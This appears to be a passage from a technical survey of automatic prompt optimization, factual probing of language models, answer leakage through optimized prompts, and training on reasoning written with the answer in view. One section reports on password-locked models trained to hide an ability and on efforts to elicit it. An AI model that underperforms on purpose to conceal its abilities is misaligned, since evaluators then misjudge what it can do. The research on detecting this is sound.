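*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which needs neither gradients nor token probabilities. A language model reads a list of earlier prompts sorted by their accuracy on the training set, a few example questions and a request for a better prompt, then writes up to eight new prompts. The program measures their training accuracy, adds them to the list and repeats.

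On GSM8K, the best prompt found for Google's PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, the model answered 80.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. People can read and reuse these prompts, and a sentence this general cannot contain the answers.

The winning prompt's training score still tends to overstate its accuracy on new questions, because the search favors prompts that were lucky on the training set. Suppose 200 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the search scores each on its own random sample of 100 questions. The best will score about 82% by chance, but only about 70% on new questions. When all the prompts are scored on the same training questions, they partly share the same luck, and the gap is usually smaller. Yang and colleagues report that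 optimizing accuracy on a small training set was enough for high test accuracy. The gap matters little if it is similar for every prompt, since the ranking then stays the same.

### Does training likelihood predict test accuracy?

Accuracy and likelihood can rank prompts differently, because accuracy depends only on which answer is most likely, while likelihood depends on the probability of the right answer. This invented example with four yes-or-no questions shows the difference.

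| | Probability of the right answer | Correct answers | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 4 | −2.04 |
| Prompt B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 3 | −0.95 |

A search that maximizes likelihood picks prompt B, which gets one more question wrong.

In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to write prompts, with the aim that it writes higher-scoring prompts more often. They first planned to score each prompt by multiplying the likelihood of the training answers given the prompt by the probability of the prompt itself under a reference language model, which favors natural wording.

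To check the first quantity, the log-likelihood of the training answers, they sampled 1,000 prompts across six classification tasks, which covered film reviews, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. For each prompt they computed this likelihood and the accuracy on the training and test questions. On all six tasks, training accuracy correlated more strongly with test accuracy than the likelihood did, and they describe the likelihood's correlation as weak on most of them. They therefore replaced the likelihood with the number of training questions answered correctly, plus a small constant to keep the score above zero.

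The test doesn't show why likelihood did worse. Training accuracy has an advantage because it is the same measure as test accuracy, and Cho, Kim and colleagues do not report whether training likelihood predicts test likelihood. Their scoring of classification may also contribute, because it takes the most probable label word as the model's prediction even if all the label words are unlikely. If the right answer is "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01, its prediction is correct, but the log-likelihood is only −3.9. A prompt that teaches the model to reply with a single word could raise the likelihood greatly without changing the accuracy. Surface cues of this kind also affect probability rewards.

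Replacing likelihood with accuracy in the score also gave natural wording much more weight. With 32 training questions, raising the probability of every right answer from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the likelihood by about 340, while going from 16 to 20 correct answers multiplies the new score by only 1.25. But accuracy is coarse on small training sets. With 16 questions it has only 17 possible values, so many prompts tie even when their likelihoods differ.

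The final method averaged 78.7% on the six tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 76.0% for the next best optimizer and 65.2% for handwritten prompts. These results reflect the whole system, including its training algorithm and its memory of earlier prompts, so they do not directly compare the two scores.

### The best prompt may not resemble the task

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied models simple enough that they could test every possible prompt up to a given length. One model predicts coin flips. Each sequence in its training data came from one of two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. The prompt is a short series of flips, chosen to maximize the expected log-likelihood of the flips that follow.

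If the task is to predict the 70% coin, a natural prompt would be seven heads and three tails. After seeing this prompt, an ideal predictor would still give the 20% coin a probability of about 0.3%. After ten heads, that probability falls to about 0.0004%, so ten heads is the better prompt, even though a 70% coin rarely produces such a run.

The mismatch can be larger for a task absent from training, such as predicting a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After six heads and four tails, the ideal predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 70% coin and predicts heads on the next flip with probability 69%. After five heads and five tails, it assigns about 80% to the 70% coin, and its prediction is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which matches the coin's actual rate.

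The best prompt therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which users of real language models rarely know in detail. The oddness of a prompt like the one *AutoPrompt* found for film reviews is not by itself evidence that the model is exploiting something unrelated to the task.

The researchers also searched for prompts using limited samples from the task, as practical methods must. The search often missed the best prompt, and more data did not always help. Many prompts had almost the same loss, so these mistakes barely worsened predictions, but they make it risky to draw conclusions about a task from the prompt the search selects. These models handle only sequences of zeros and ones, which the paper calls a drastic simplification of language.

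### Calibration on classes seen and unseen in tuning

Rewarding the log-likelihood, like rewarding other proper scoring rules, helps calibration less on questions unlike those in training. CoOp is a clear example, because a user can add new class names to CLIP after tuning.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and Wei (2024) split the classes in each of the 11 datasets in half, tuned contexts on one half with 16 images per class, and tested on both halves. The table gives averages over the datasets. The last three rows are variants of CoOp meant to work better on new classes.

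| Method | Accuracy, seen classes | Accuracy, unseen classes | Calibration error, seen | Calibration error, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 69.5% | 74.3% | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| CoOp | 83.0% | 61.7% | 0.031 | 0.146 |
| CoCoOp | 80.6% | 72.5% | 0.036 | 0.061 |
| KgCoOp | 82.3% | 72.2% | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| CoOp with DOR | 83.2% | 72.0% | 0.027 | 0.065 |

On new images of the training classes, CoOp raised accuracy by more than 13 points and slightly improved calibration. But it lowered accuracy by almost 13 points and tripled the calibration error on unseen classes, which testing only on the training classes would not have revealed.

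Wang, Li and Wei trace the overconfidence to the loss. To make the right class more likely, training has to increase the gap between the image's similarity to the right class name and its similarity to the wrong ones. The image vectors cannot change, so training spreads the vectors of the class names apart, including those of names it never used. In a choice between two classes with similarities of 0.30 and 0.29, CLIP gives the first a probability of 73%. If the similarities become 0.31 and 0.28, the probability rises to 95%. Training raises confidence on both seen and unseen classes, but it raises accuracy only on the seen ones.

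The variants limit this in different ways:

- CoCoOp, from *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), adds to the learned vectors an adjustment that a small network computes from each image, so the context is less tied to the training classes.
- KgCoOp, from *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), keeps the class-name vectors close to those from a handwritten prompt. Confidence then stays near its original level, which suits the unseen classes but is too low for the seen ones, where accuracy has risen.
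- DOR (Dynamic Outlier Regularization), from Wang, Li and Wei, applies a similar restraint to related nouns from a dictionary database instead of the training classes. The seen classes can therefore still move apart.

Confidence can also be corrected after tuning, usually by temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number chosen on labeled data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, found that a correction fitted to seen classes can worsen calibration on unseen ones. For a different tuning method on ImageNet, it reduced the calibration error from 0.048 to 0.019 on seen classes but raised it from 0.016 to 0.039 on unseen ones. The tuned model had been underconfident on the seen classes, so the correction raised its confidence on all classes. Their alternative, Distance-Aware Calibration, lowers confidence more when tuning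 has moved a class's name further from the training classes. It reduced CoOp's error on unseen classes by an average of 0.068, but it can't recover the lost accuracy because it doesn't change the predicted class.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, repeated the comparison and added two terms to the loss. One encourages large, consistent gaps between the right class and its closest rival. The other keeps the average position and spread of the class-name vectors close to the original. On unseen classes, CoOp's calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.048, and its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.3%, still below untuned CLIP's 74.3%. On seen classes, the error fell from 0.064 to 0.029.

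That starting error of 0.064 is about twice the one in the table above. A large part of the difference comes from one dataset of aircraft models, where the error was 0.257; without it, the average would be 0.044. Both studies found that the problem is larger for unseen classes. All these results come from image classification, so the size of the effect could be quite different in language models.

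### How current optimizers score a context

Most recent systems that optimize text do not use the likelihood of a reference answer. GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely used prompt optimizers, choose among proposed prompts using a task metric the user supplies, such as accuracy. GEPA also has a language model read written feedback on failed attempts and revise the prompt. A user could supply likelihood as the metric, but usually doesn't.

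Other systems build a larger context. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2026), a language model edits a database of notes and can search the web for missing facts. Its feedback can be a numerical score, a checkable reward or written criticism. When the system kept only one version of the notes, its English-to-Chokwe translations got much worse after a single edit of about 200 tokens, and later edits did not fix the problem. The researchers therefore keep several versions, test them on validation questions and always include the previous best among the candidates.

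GraphMemory, the system from Farhat and colleagues, stores short lessons from earlier questions and retrieves only the lessons relevant to a new question. A language model writes the lessons after reviewing each attempt, and the researchers select the version of the memory with the highest validation accuracy.

| System | What it changes | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt (2020) | Tokens | Likelihood of the reference label |
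| CoOp (2021) and its variants | Learned vectors | Likelihood of the reference label, often with added terms |
| OPRO (2023) | Instructions | Training accuracy |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | Task metric |
| GEPA | Instructions | Task metric and written feedback |
| GFlowPO (2026) | Instructions | Number of correct answers and natural wording |
| Context training (2026) | Database of notes | Scores or written criticism |
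| GraphMemory (2026) | Stored lessons | Written reflection, then validation accuracy |
| EMO (2026) | Instructions for a single question | A judge's written feedback and score |

Methods that need a gradient therefore often use likelihood, while methods in which a language model writes the candidates rarely do. One practical reason is that users of many commercial models cannot get the probability of an answer they supply. Another is that a reliable estimate would require several reasoning traces per question if the model reasons before answering.

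Xia and colleagues use the likelihood loss to explain EMO, but the system improves its instructions while answering a new question, when it has no reference answer and so cannot compute that loss. Instead, a second language model criticizes each attempt without seeing the correct answer, and the system revises the instructions and tries again. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy by 9.1 percentage points over a single attempt with the original instructions. The second model may still work out an answer and pass it on, so the system forbids it from disclosing one and rejects revised instructions that appear to contain an answer.

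## Does an optimized prompt reveal knowledge or supply the answer?

AutoPrompt's film-review prompt made no sense as an instruction, yet it worked on reviews that the search had never used. A prompt can carry information about an answer without containing its words. This weakens a common argument from such results, which is that if a prompt makes the right answer likely without containing it, the knowledge must already have been in the model.

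Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, applied this reasoning to LAMA, a test of facts such as birthplaces and employers. Each question is a sentence with a blank for BERT to fill in. BERT may fail with one wording and succeed with another, so they treated its score with any one prompt as a lower bound on its knowledge. They raised BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% by mining phrases from Wikipedia, paraphrasing, and combining several prompts. They also tried to optimize prompts directly with gradients, but in preliminary runs this was unstable and often produced unnatural English.

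A score is a lower bound on a model's knowledge only if every correct answer comes from the model rather than the prompt. The search for prompts used different facts from the test, so the prompts could not list the test answers, but the prompts could still favor common answers. Always giving the most common answer for each relation (such as "place of birth") would score 22.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, that strategy scored 2.2%, and the improvement from their prompts shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8.

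### Running the search on an untrained model

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested how much a prompt search can learn from its training facts. They replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it learned in pretraining, and then searched for prompts. Any systematic success had to come from the search. Their method, OptiPrompt, which learns vectors instead of choosing words, got 19.9% of the facts right on this randomized model, almost entirely by finding prompts that produce the most common answer whatever the question. On pretrained BERT, it got 50.8% right.

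AutoPrompt, which has to use real tokens, got 0% on the randomized model. On pretrained BERT, however, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. With "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", BERT gave "bishop" as the position held by every person in the test, which is right for 27.3% of them. The search had excluded prompts that contained answers or proper nouns. Ordinary rewording can have a similar effect. Adding "a" to "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

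BERT may also encode some of the facts with common answers, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts it encodes. Zhong and colleagues instead trained three predictors on the same facts and called a test fact easy if any of them got it right. One predictor only associates words in the subject's name with answers. For example, it learned that organizations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA. The other two were copies of BERT, one with some of its weights randomized before training and the other with all of them randomized. The table gives accuracy in percent.

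| Prompts | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement could have come from patterns in the training facts. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point gain on hard facts is better evidence of recall, although the three predictors may have missed some patterns that a prompt can use.

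The same breakdown changes the meaning of an earlier result. Jiang and colleagues found that changing "plays in" to "plays at" in questions about athletes' positions added 23.2 points. This gain may not mean that the new wording asks the question better, because with it the model got 56.7% of the easy facts right but 0.2% of the hard ones, and the answer to all the easy ones is "midfielder".

### Matching the answer frequencies

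Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a set of questions with the same relations as LAMA, but made every answer to a relation equally common. With handwritten prompts, the accuracy of a larger BERT model fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the balanced set. For each relation, the model still gave one of its five most frequent answers to 52% of the balanced questions on average, although the five most common right answers were correct for only 8%. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because a balanced set contains more obscure answers, which BERT is less likely to know.

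They then hid the subject, so BERT had to fill in a birthplace without the person's name. In more than half of the relations, its predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6.

Prompts tended to be more accurate when their predictions without a subject more closely matched LAMA's answer frequencies. When the task was to predict where a person worked, "used to work in" scored 11.0% and "was born in" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about birthplace, but it matches the answer frequencies much better, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.2 instead of 19.1. It may also help that some people work where they were born.

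BERT dates from 2018 and contains far less knowledge than current models, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. But *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still called it unclear whether optimized prompts leak new knowledge into the models.

### An incorrect instruction that helped

Newer optimizers have a language model write the prompt, which makes it readable, but it can still exploit answer frequencies. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about which of three characters tell the truth. Sometimes the clues don't show whether one of the characters is truthful, and the right answer for that character is "unknown".

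One optimized prompt did especially well. The researchers tested each of its eight sections alone and then removed each in turn, and one section had a clear effect. It contained an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and a false claim that the puzzles always have definitive answers. The claim came from a second language model that criticized Claude's attempts without seeing the correct answers. In one batch, Claude had answered "unknown" throughout, and the critic wrongly concluded that all three characters in a puzzle were telling the truth, although the clues left one undetermined. The instruction helped because Claude is usually wrong when it answers "unknown". Prompts written with access to the correct answers gave more accurate but less forceful advice, and Claude still often gave up early.

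Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the prompt discourages a rare answer. The prompt may also have elicited some real ability by making Claude work longer. A random guess about three characters is right only one time in eight, so a model that hasn't worked out any of them gains little by guessing. If it has worked out two, a guess about the third is right half the time. Measuring accuracy on puzzles with definite answers, split by how many characters the model had already worked out, would help separate guessing from extra work.

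The prompts do not seem to contain answers to particular questions. When the researchers put wrong answers in the training feedback, accuracy did not fall significantly on any of three tasks. The main tests had about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, so a smaller one is possible. Accuracy on the 30 training questions was also about the same after ten passes over them as after one. Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly supplies advice about format and general approach.

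### Forcing and storing answers

A search aimed at a single question can do much more. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. They searched for up to ten tokens to place before the passage that would make the target the most likely next token. They used Falcon and Llama models with 7 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 40 billion.

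| Target token | Share of targets the search could force |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | At least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% |
| A token drawn at random from the vocabulary (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

The true shares could be higher, since the search may have missed some prompts that work. Adding four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. So when a search can target a chosen answer, its success is very weak evidence that the model knew that answer. A useful control is to run the same search for wrong answers and compare the success rates.

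The amount of information in a prompt helps explain this. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so choosing one takes 16 bits, while a ten-token prompt can carry up to 160. A prompt shared by many questions has less room per question. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most 78 bits. Specifying one of 100 equally likely answers takes 6.6 bits, so such a prompt could specify the answers to only about a dozen questions, not a thousand. It could still easily encode a general preference for "midfielder".

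Learned vectors hold far more. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector before a text and trained only that vector until the model predicted the text almost perfectly. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book. The model's ability to predict English helped, but a vector could also hold 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. In both cases the vector supplied roughly 4,500 to 4,900 bits that the model lacked, enough to specify about 700 answers at 6.6 bits each.

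Kuratov and colleagues trained each vector to store one text, so prompt tuning may use little of this capacity. But looking up the words closest to a learned vector cannot rule out that the vector contains answers. A better check is to test the prompt on questions that were left out of the search.

### What bias corrections can remove

Several methods try to cancel the bias a prompt creates toward certain answers. Contextual calibration gives the model a content-free input, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.8 and "negative" 0.2 for "N/A", then 0.7 and 0.3 for a real film review. Dividing the second pair by the first gives 0.875 and 1.5, or 0.37 and 0.63 after rescaling, so the corrected label is "negative".

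Batch calibration estimates the preference from the average probabilities over a batch of unlabeled test inputs. This avoids the need for a neutral input, but if most of the reviews really are positive, the correction removes a justified preference. Holtzman and colleagues' division similarly corrects for common wordings.

These corrections need a fixed list of possible answers, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, so they don't suit open-ended questions. They also apply the same adjustment to every input, whereas many surface cues vary from one input to the next. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, analyze cases such as guessing a person's occupation from a biography, where the pronouns are a cue. Under their assumptions, a cue shifts the model's log-odds by

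log [P(cue | first label) / P(cue | second label)]

where the probabilities are frequencies in the training data. Suppose "she" is four times as common in biographies of nurses as in those of surgeons, and "he" is four times as common in those of surgeons. If the rest of a biography fits both jobs equally well, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 80% with "she" and 20% with "he". A content-free input contains neither pronoun. The resulting correction moves both predictions in the same direction and leaves the gap in log-odds between them unchanged.

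Matton and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite each text with the cue changed, then average the predictions over the versions. On two text classification benchmarks, this worked better than the test-time corrections they compared it with, but the user must know which cue to change.

No correction can add knowledge that is missing from a model's predictions. If BERT gives each answer the same probability with and without a person's name, dividing one probability by the other gives every answer a score of 1.

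### Penalizing a rewrite that gives the answer away

A prompt can supply the answer most easily when it is written separately for each question. To discourage this, *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* penalizes its query refiner if the rewritten question lowers the perplexity of the reference answer too much. Apart from this penalty, the refiner earns 1 if the solver, the model that answers the rewritten question, is right and 0 if not. The refiner never sees the reference answer, so it can leak only an answer it has guessed, worked out or memorized.

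The refiner also helped models it had not trained with. Across seven benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 54.1% to 57.4%. The refiner has only 4 billion parameters, but that is weak evidence that its rewrites merely elicited what the Llama model already knew, because the refiner may be better at mathematics. It starts from Qwen3-4B, and even the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.2% on a set of MATH problems, about the same as the Llama model's 64.6%. The refiner could therefore do most of a calculation in the rewrite and leave the last steps to the solver. The penalty might not catch this, because the answer could still be hard to predict without doing those steps.

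### Prompts that elicit real ability

Some prompts bring out an ability the model already had. The clearest cases are models trained to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, the models imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The password has no information about the questions, so it cannot supply the answers.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tried to bring out such hidden abilities without the password. Fine-tuning was most effective, and putting worked examples in the prompt had moderate success. A failed search for a prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent.

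Evidence also comes from models that are not deliberately hiding anything. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports that asking about facts in several ways reveals more of a model's knowledge than the best single template does. Saglam and Kalogerias adjusted the vectors of a prompt containing worked examples to make the answers to those examples more likely. Their tasks use random strings, so the model cannot have learned the answers in pretraining, and the adjustment does not use the answer to the final question. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 17% to 36% on a task that requires inferring a format from examples, but did not change on two other tasks.

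### Measuring how much information was added

If a little new information produces a large improvement, most of the ability was probably there already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure for fine-tuning. Just before the model trains on each example for the first time, they record the cost of its label in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost under the final model:

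excess description length = total cost during the first pass − n × average cost on new examples after training

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits on new questions. At 0.1 bits per label throughout, the total loss would be 100 bits, and the excess is whatever a model loses beyond that. The first model reaches 0.1 after ten examples, so its total is 10 + 99 = 109 bits and its excess is 9. The second improves steadily and averages 0.55 bits, so its total is 550 bits and its excess is 450. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching. If the labels are random, the loss stays at 1 bit and the excess is zero, so a low excess suggests elicitation only if the model also improved.

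Related experiments in *Bits That Count* found that when training elicits an ability, a few bits in a single example can be enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the performance gap.

This measure still needs a control for answer frequency. Learning to answer "midfielder" every time also takes only a few bits, and it would raise accuracy on the LAMA questions about athletes' positions from 0.5% with the handwritten prompt to 42%. A small amount of added information therefore rules out a long list of stored answers, but not a bias toward a frequent answer.

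### Testing one prompt

On LAMA's questions about which continent a place is in, BERT gets 25.4% of 975 places right with the handwritten prompt "is located in" and 86.3% with OptiPrompt.

1. **Use new questions.** None of these facts appeared in the search, so the prompt cannot have stored their answers one by one.
2. **Find out what is possible without knowledge.** The right answer is "Antarctica" for 72.3% of the places, and OptiPrompt reached exactly 72.3% on BERT with random weights. Most of the 86.3% could therefore come from one frequent answer. For models whose weights are not available, the share of the most common answer is a simple substitute.
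3. **Score the other answers separately.** On the 270 places outside Antarctica, accuracy rose from 3.0% to 50.7%. A prompt that only favored "Antarctica" would have scored zero on them.
4. **Hide or swap the subject.** If BERT names Europe just as often when it can't see the place, some of those 50.7% are lucky guesses. If its answers follow the place names, they are better evidence of knowledge.
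5. **Try a plain instruction with the same format.** "Is located in" does not ask for a continent. For Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT answered "Wales", which is true but counts as wrong. A handwritten prompt that asks for a continent might recover much of the improvement without any search.

The first three checks suggest that BERT knows the continents of many more places than the handwritten prompt revealed, but fewer than the 86.3% score implies. For Snowdon, OptiPrompt changed BERT's answer from "Wales" to "Antarctica".

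## Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

A prompt shared by many questions can contain only a little information about each answer. Some training methods instead show a model the whole answer while it writes the reasoning it will later learn from.

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version. A model reads a few worked examples, then writes a trace and an answer for each training question. The program keeps the traces that end in the reference answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. This loop eventually stalls because questions the model always gets wrong add no traces to the training set. For these questions, STaR adds a step called rationalization, in which the model sees the reference answer as a hint and writes a justification for it. If the justification ends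 in that answer, the program adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had worked from the question alone.

With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, where it supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training questions, it made little difference (10.1% to 10.7%).

Some traces reached the right answer without supporting it. One question asks where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the reference answer is "train station". A model trained with some hints wrote that people wait for flights at airports, and that the answer was therefore the train station.

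### Two meanings of "given the answer"

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out which traces a method like this should train on. They treat the trace as a hidden variable, since the data contains questions and answers but not the reasoning between them. Their method, TRICE, maximizes the logarithm of the answer's probability averaged over traces, which is also JEPO's goal. If the answer can be read directly off the end of a trace, the gradient is the average of ∇ log p(z | q) over traces drawn from

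p(z | q, a) = p(z | q) × p(a | q, z) / p(a | q)

This distribution, called the posterior, contains only traces that the model could write from the question alone, reweighted by how likely each is to lead to the answer. Adding the answer to the prompt changes the model's input, so the resulting traces may not follow the same distribution. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of trace | Probability from the question alone | Chance of ending in the reference answer | Share of the posterior |
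|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the answer | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Makes a mistake on the way | 89.9% | 1% | 9% |
| States the right answer at once, then justifies it | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

A model given the answer might write the third kind of trace half the time, and a filter on final answers would keep all of those traces.

TRICE therefore has the model write its reasoning from the question alone. It stores one trace per question and replaces that trace whenever a new attempt is correct. It uses traces written with the answer in view only to fill this store at the start. But a question that the model solves 2% of the time needs about 50 attempts per replacement, so the hardest questions keep their initial traces longest.

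Phan and colleagues also tried training a second model to write traces with the answer in view. In some runs its traces shrank to nothing. In others it reasoned much as if it had not been given the answer, then gave the right answer even when its reasoning had led to a different one. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE reached 72.8% accuracy and STaR reached 62.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hint, because STaR also trains for many steps on the same traces and gives hard questions less weight.

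### The case for showing the answer

*ExPO* (2025) has the model write explanations after seeing the answer, and uses them to get GRPO started on problems that the model always fails. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the posterior formula to justify a similar approach. They prove that, on average, the reference answer is at least as probable after a trace drawn from the posterior as after one written from the question alone. In the table above, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.82.

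The proof applies to traces sampled from the posterior, but the actual traces come from a prompt. The proof also defines a trace's quality as the probability of the reference answer given that trace, so a trace that states the answer in its first line can get a nearly perfect score.

Lin and colleagues took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times, gave it the answers, and had it write new reasoning. In more than half the cases, GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent and free of signs that the writer had seen the answer. Training with the full method raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, to 40.9%, compared with 35.4% for the best method that used a verifier. They prompt the model to write a monologue that reads as if it were discovering the answer for the first time, and removing this instruction often made training unstable. Training also includes reasoning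 written from the question alone, and removing it hurt results, especially in mathematics.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, warn that a model shown the answer may leak it into the reasoning trace. They first train this model, the trace writer, on the solver's successful traces, so that it learns to use the answer while still writing like a solver. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, their method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2% when the trace writer did not see the answer.

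### Changing only how the traces were written

These methods differ in many ways besides the hint. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied only the hint in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two traces per problem from the problem alone, and two more from a prompt that gave the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept the first correct trace of each kind for the 935 problems solved both ways, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with the same recipe.

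The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The code rows come from a parallel experiment with 379 programming problems, in which the "answer" was a reference solution and every program had to pass its tests. Losses are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Test | Answer hidden from the writer | Writer asked to reach the answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
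| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva, quantitative science | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, harder competitions | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+, code | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+, code | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |

On MATH-500, the loss was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the two hardest levels. The differences on the multiple-choice tests were within the noise. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model having to select an option rather than derive an answer. That may be right for MMLU, but graduate-level science questions like those in GPQA-Diamond can also need several steps. Still, the result makes *RAVR*'s gain on GPQA-Diamond easier to reconcile with the losses in mathematics.

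Traces written with the answer in view were on average about 5,800 characters shorter than those written without it. To test whether length caused the drop in performance, the researchers cut each trace written without the answer to the length of its counterpart, keeping the correct answer. A model trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0% on MATH-500, so length does not explain the drop.

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, which left little room for improvement. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started at 79.6%. It rose to 89.7% after training on traces written without the answer, and to 82.4% after training on traces written with the answer in view. A developer who compared the 82.4% only with the starting score would not learn that the other traces produced a larger gain.

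Lee and colleagues also imitated STaR by adding traces written with a hint only for the problems that Qwen3-8B had failed. This lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%, whereas rationalization had helped GPT-J. GPT-J was a far weaker model, so it may have gained more from the extra problems than it lost from the poor traces.

### The answer-first rate

Lee and colleagues measured the answer-first rate, the share of traces that mention the reference answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 26.6% when the answer was hidden and 47.4% when the model was shown the answer and had to reach it. The difference partly persisted in the models trained on these traces, whose rates on new problems with no answer shown were 36.5% and 48.7%, respectively. The model trained on traces written with the answer shown also wrote longer responses on the test, and 7.4% of them ended without a usable answer,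 compared with 0.4% for the other model.

The researchers then split the 935 traces written with the answer in view into 438 that mentioned the answer early and 497 that didn't. Early mentions may be more common on certain kinds of problem, so for the same two groups of problems, the researchers also trained models on the traces written with the answer hidden.

| Problems | Trained on hidden-answer traces | Trained on traces written toward the answer | Loss |
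|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mentioned early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| Answer mentioned later or never | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The losses differ by 21.2 points in this run and by 16.9 on average over three runs. Deleting from each early trace only the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%.

Mentioning the answer early is not always harmful, though. Of the hidden-answer traces for the first group of problems, 48.9% also mentioned the answer early, and the model trained on them still scored 94.0%. The model that wrote those traces had to find the answer before mentioning it, even if it did so quickly.

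### The instruction did most of the harm

The prompt in the main experiment revealed the answer and told the model to reach it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. One version asked the model to derive the solution first and give the answer only at the end. Two others, labeled "final-check" and "out-of-band", were neutral.

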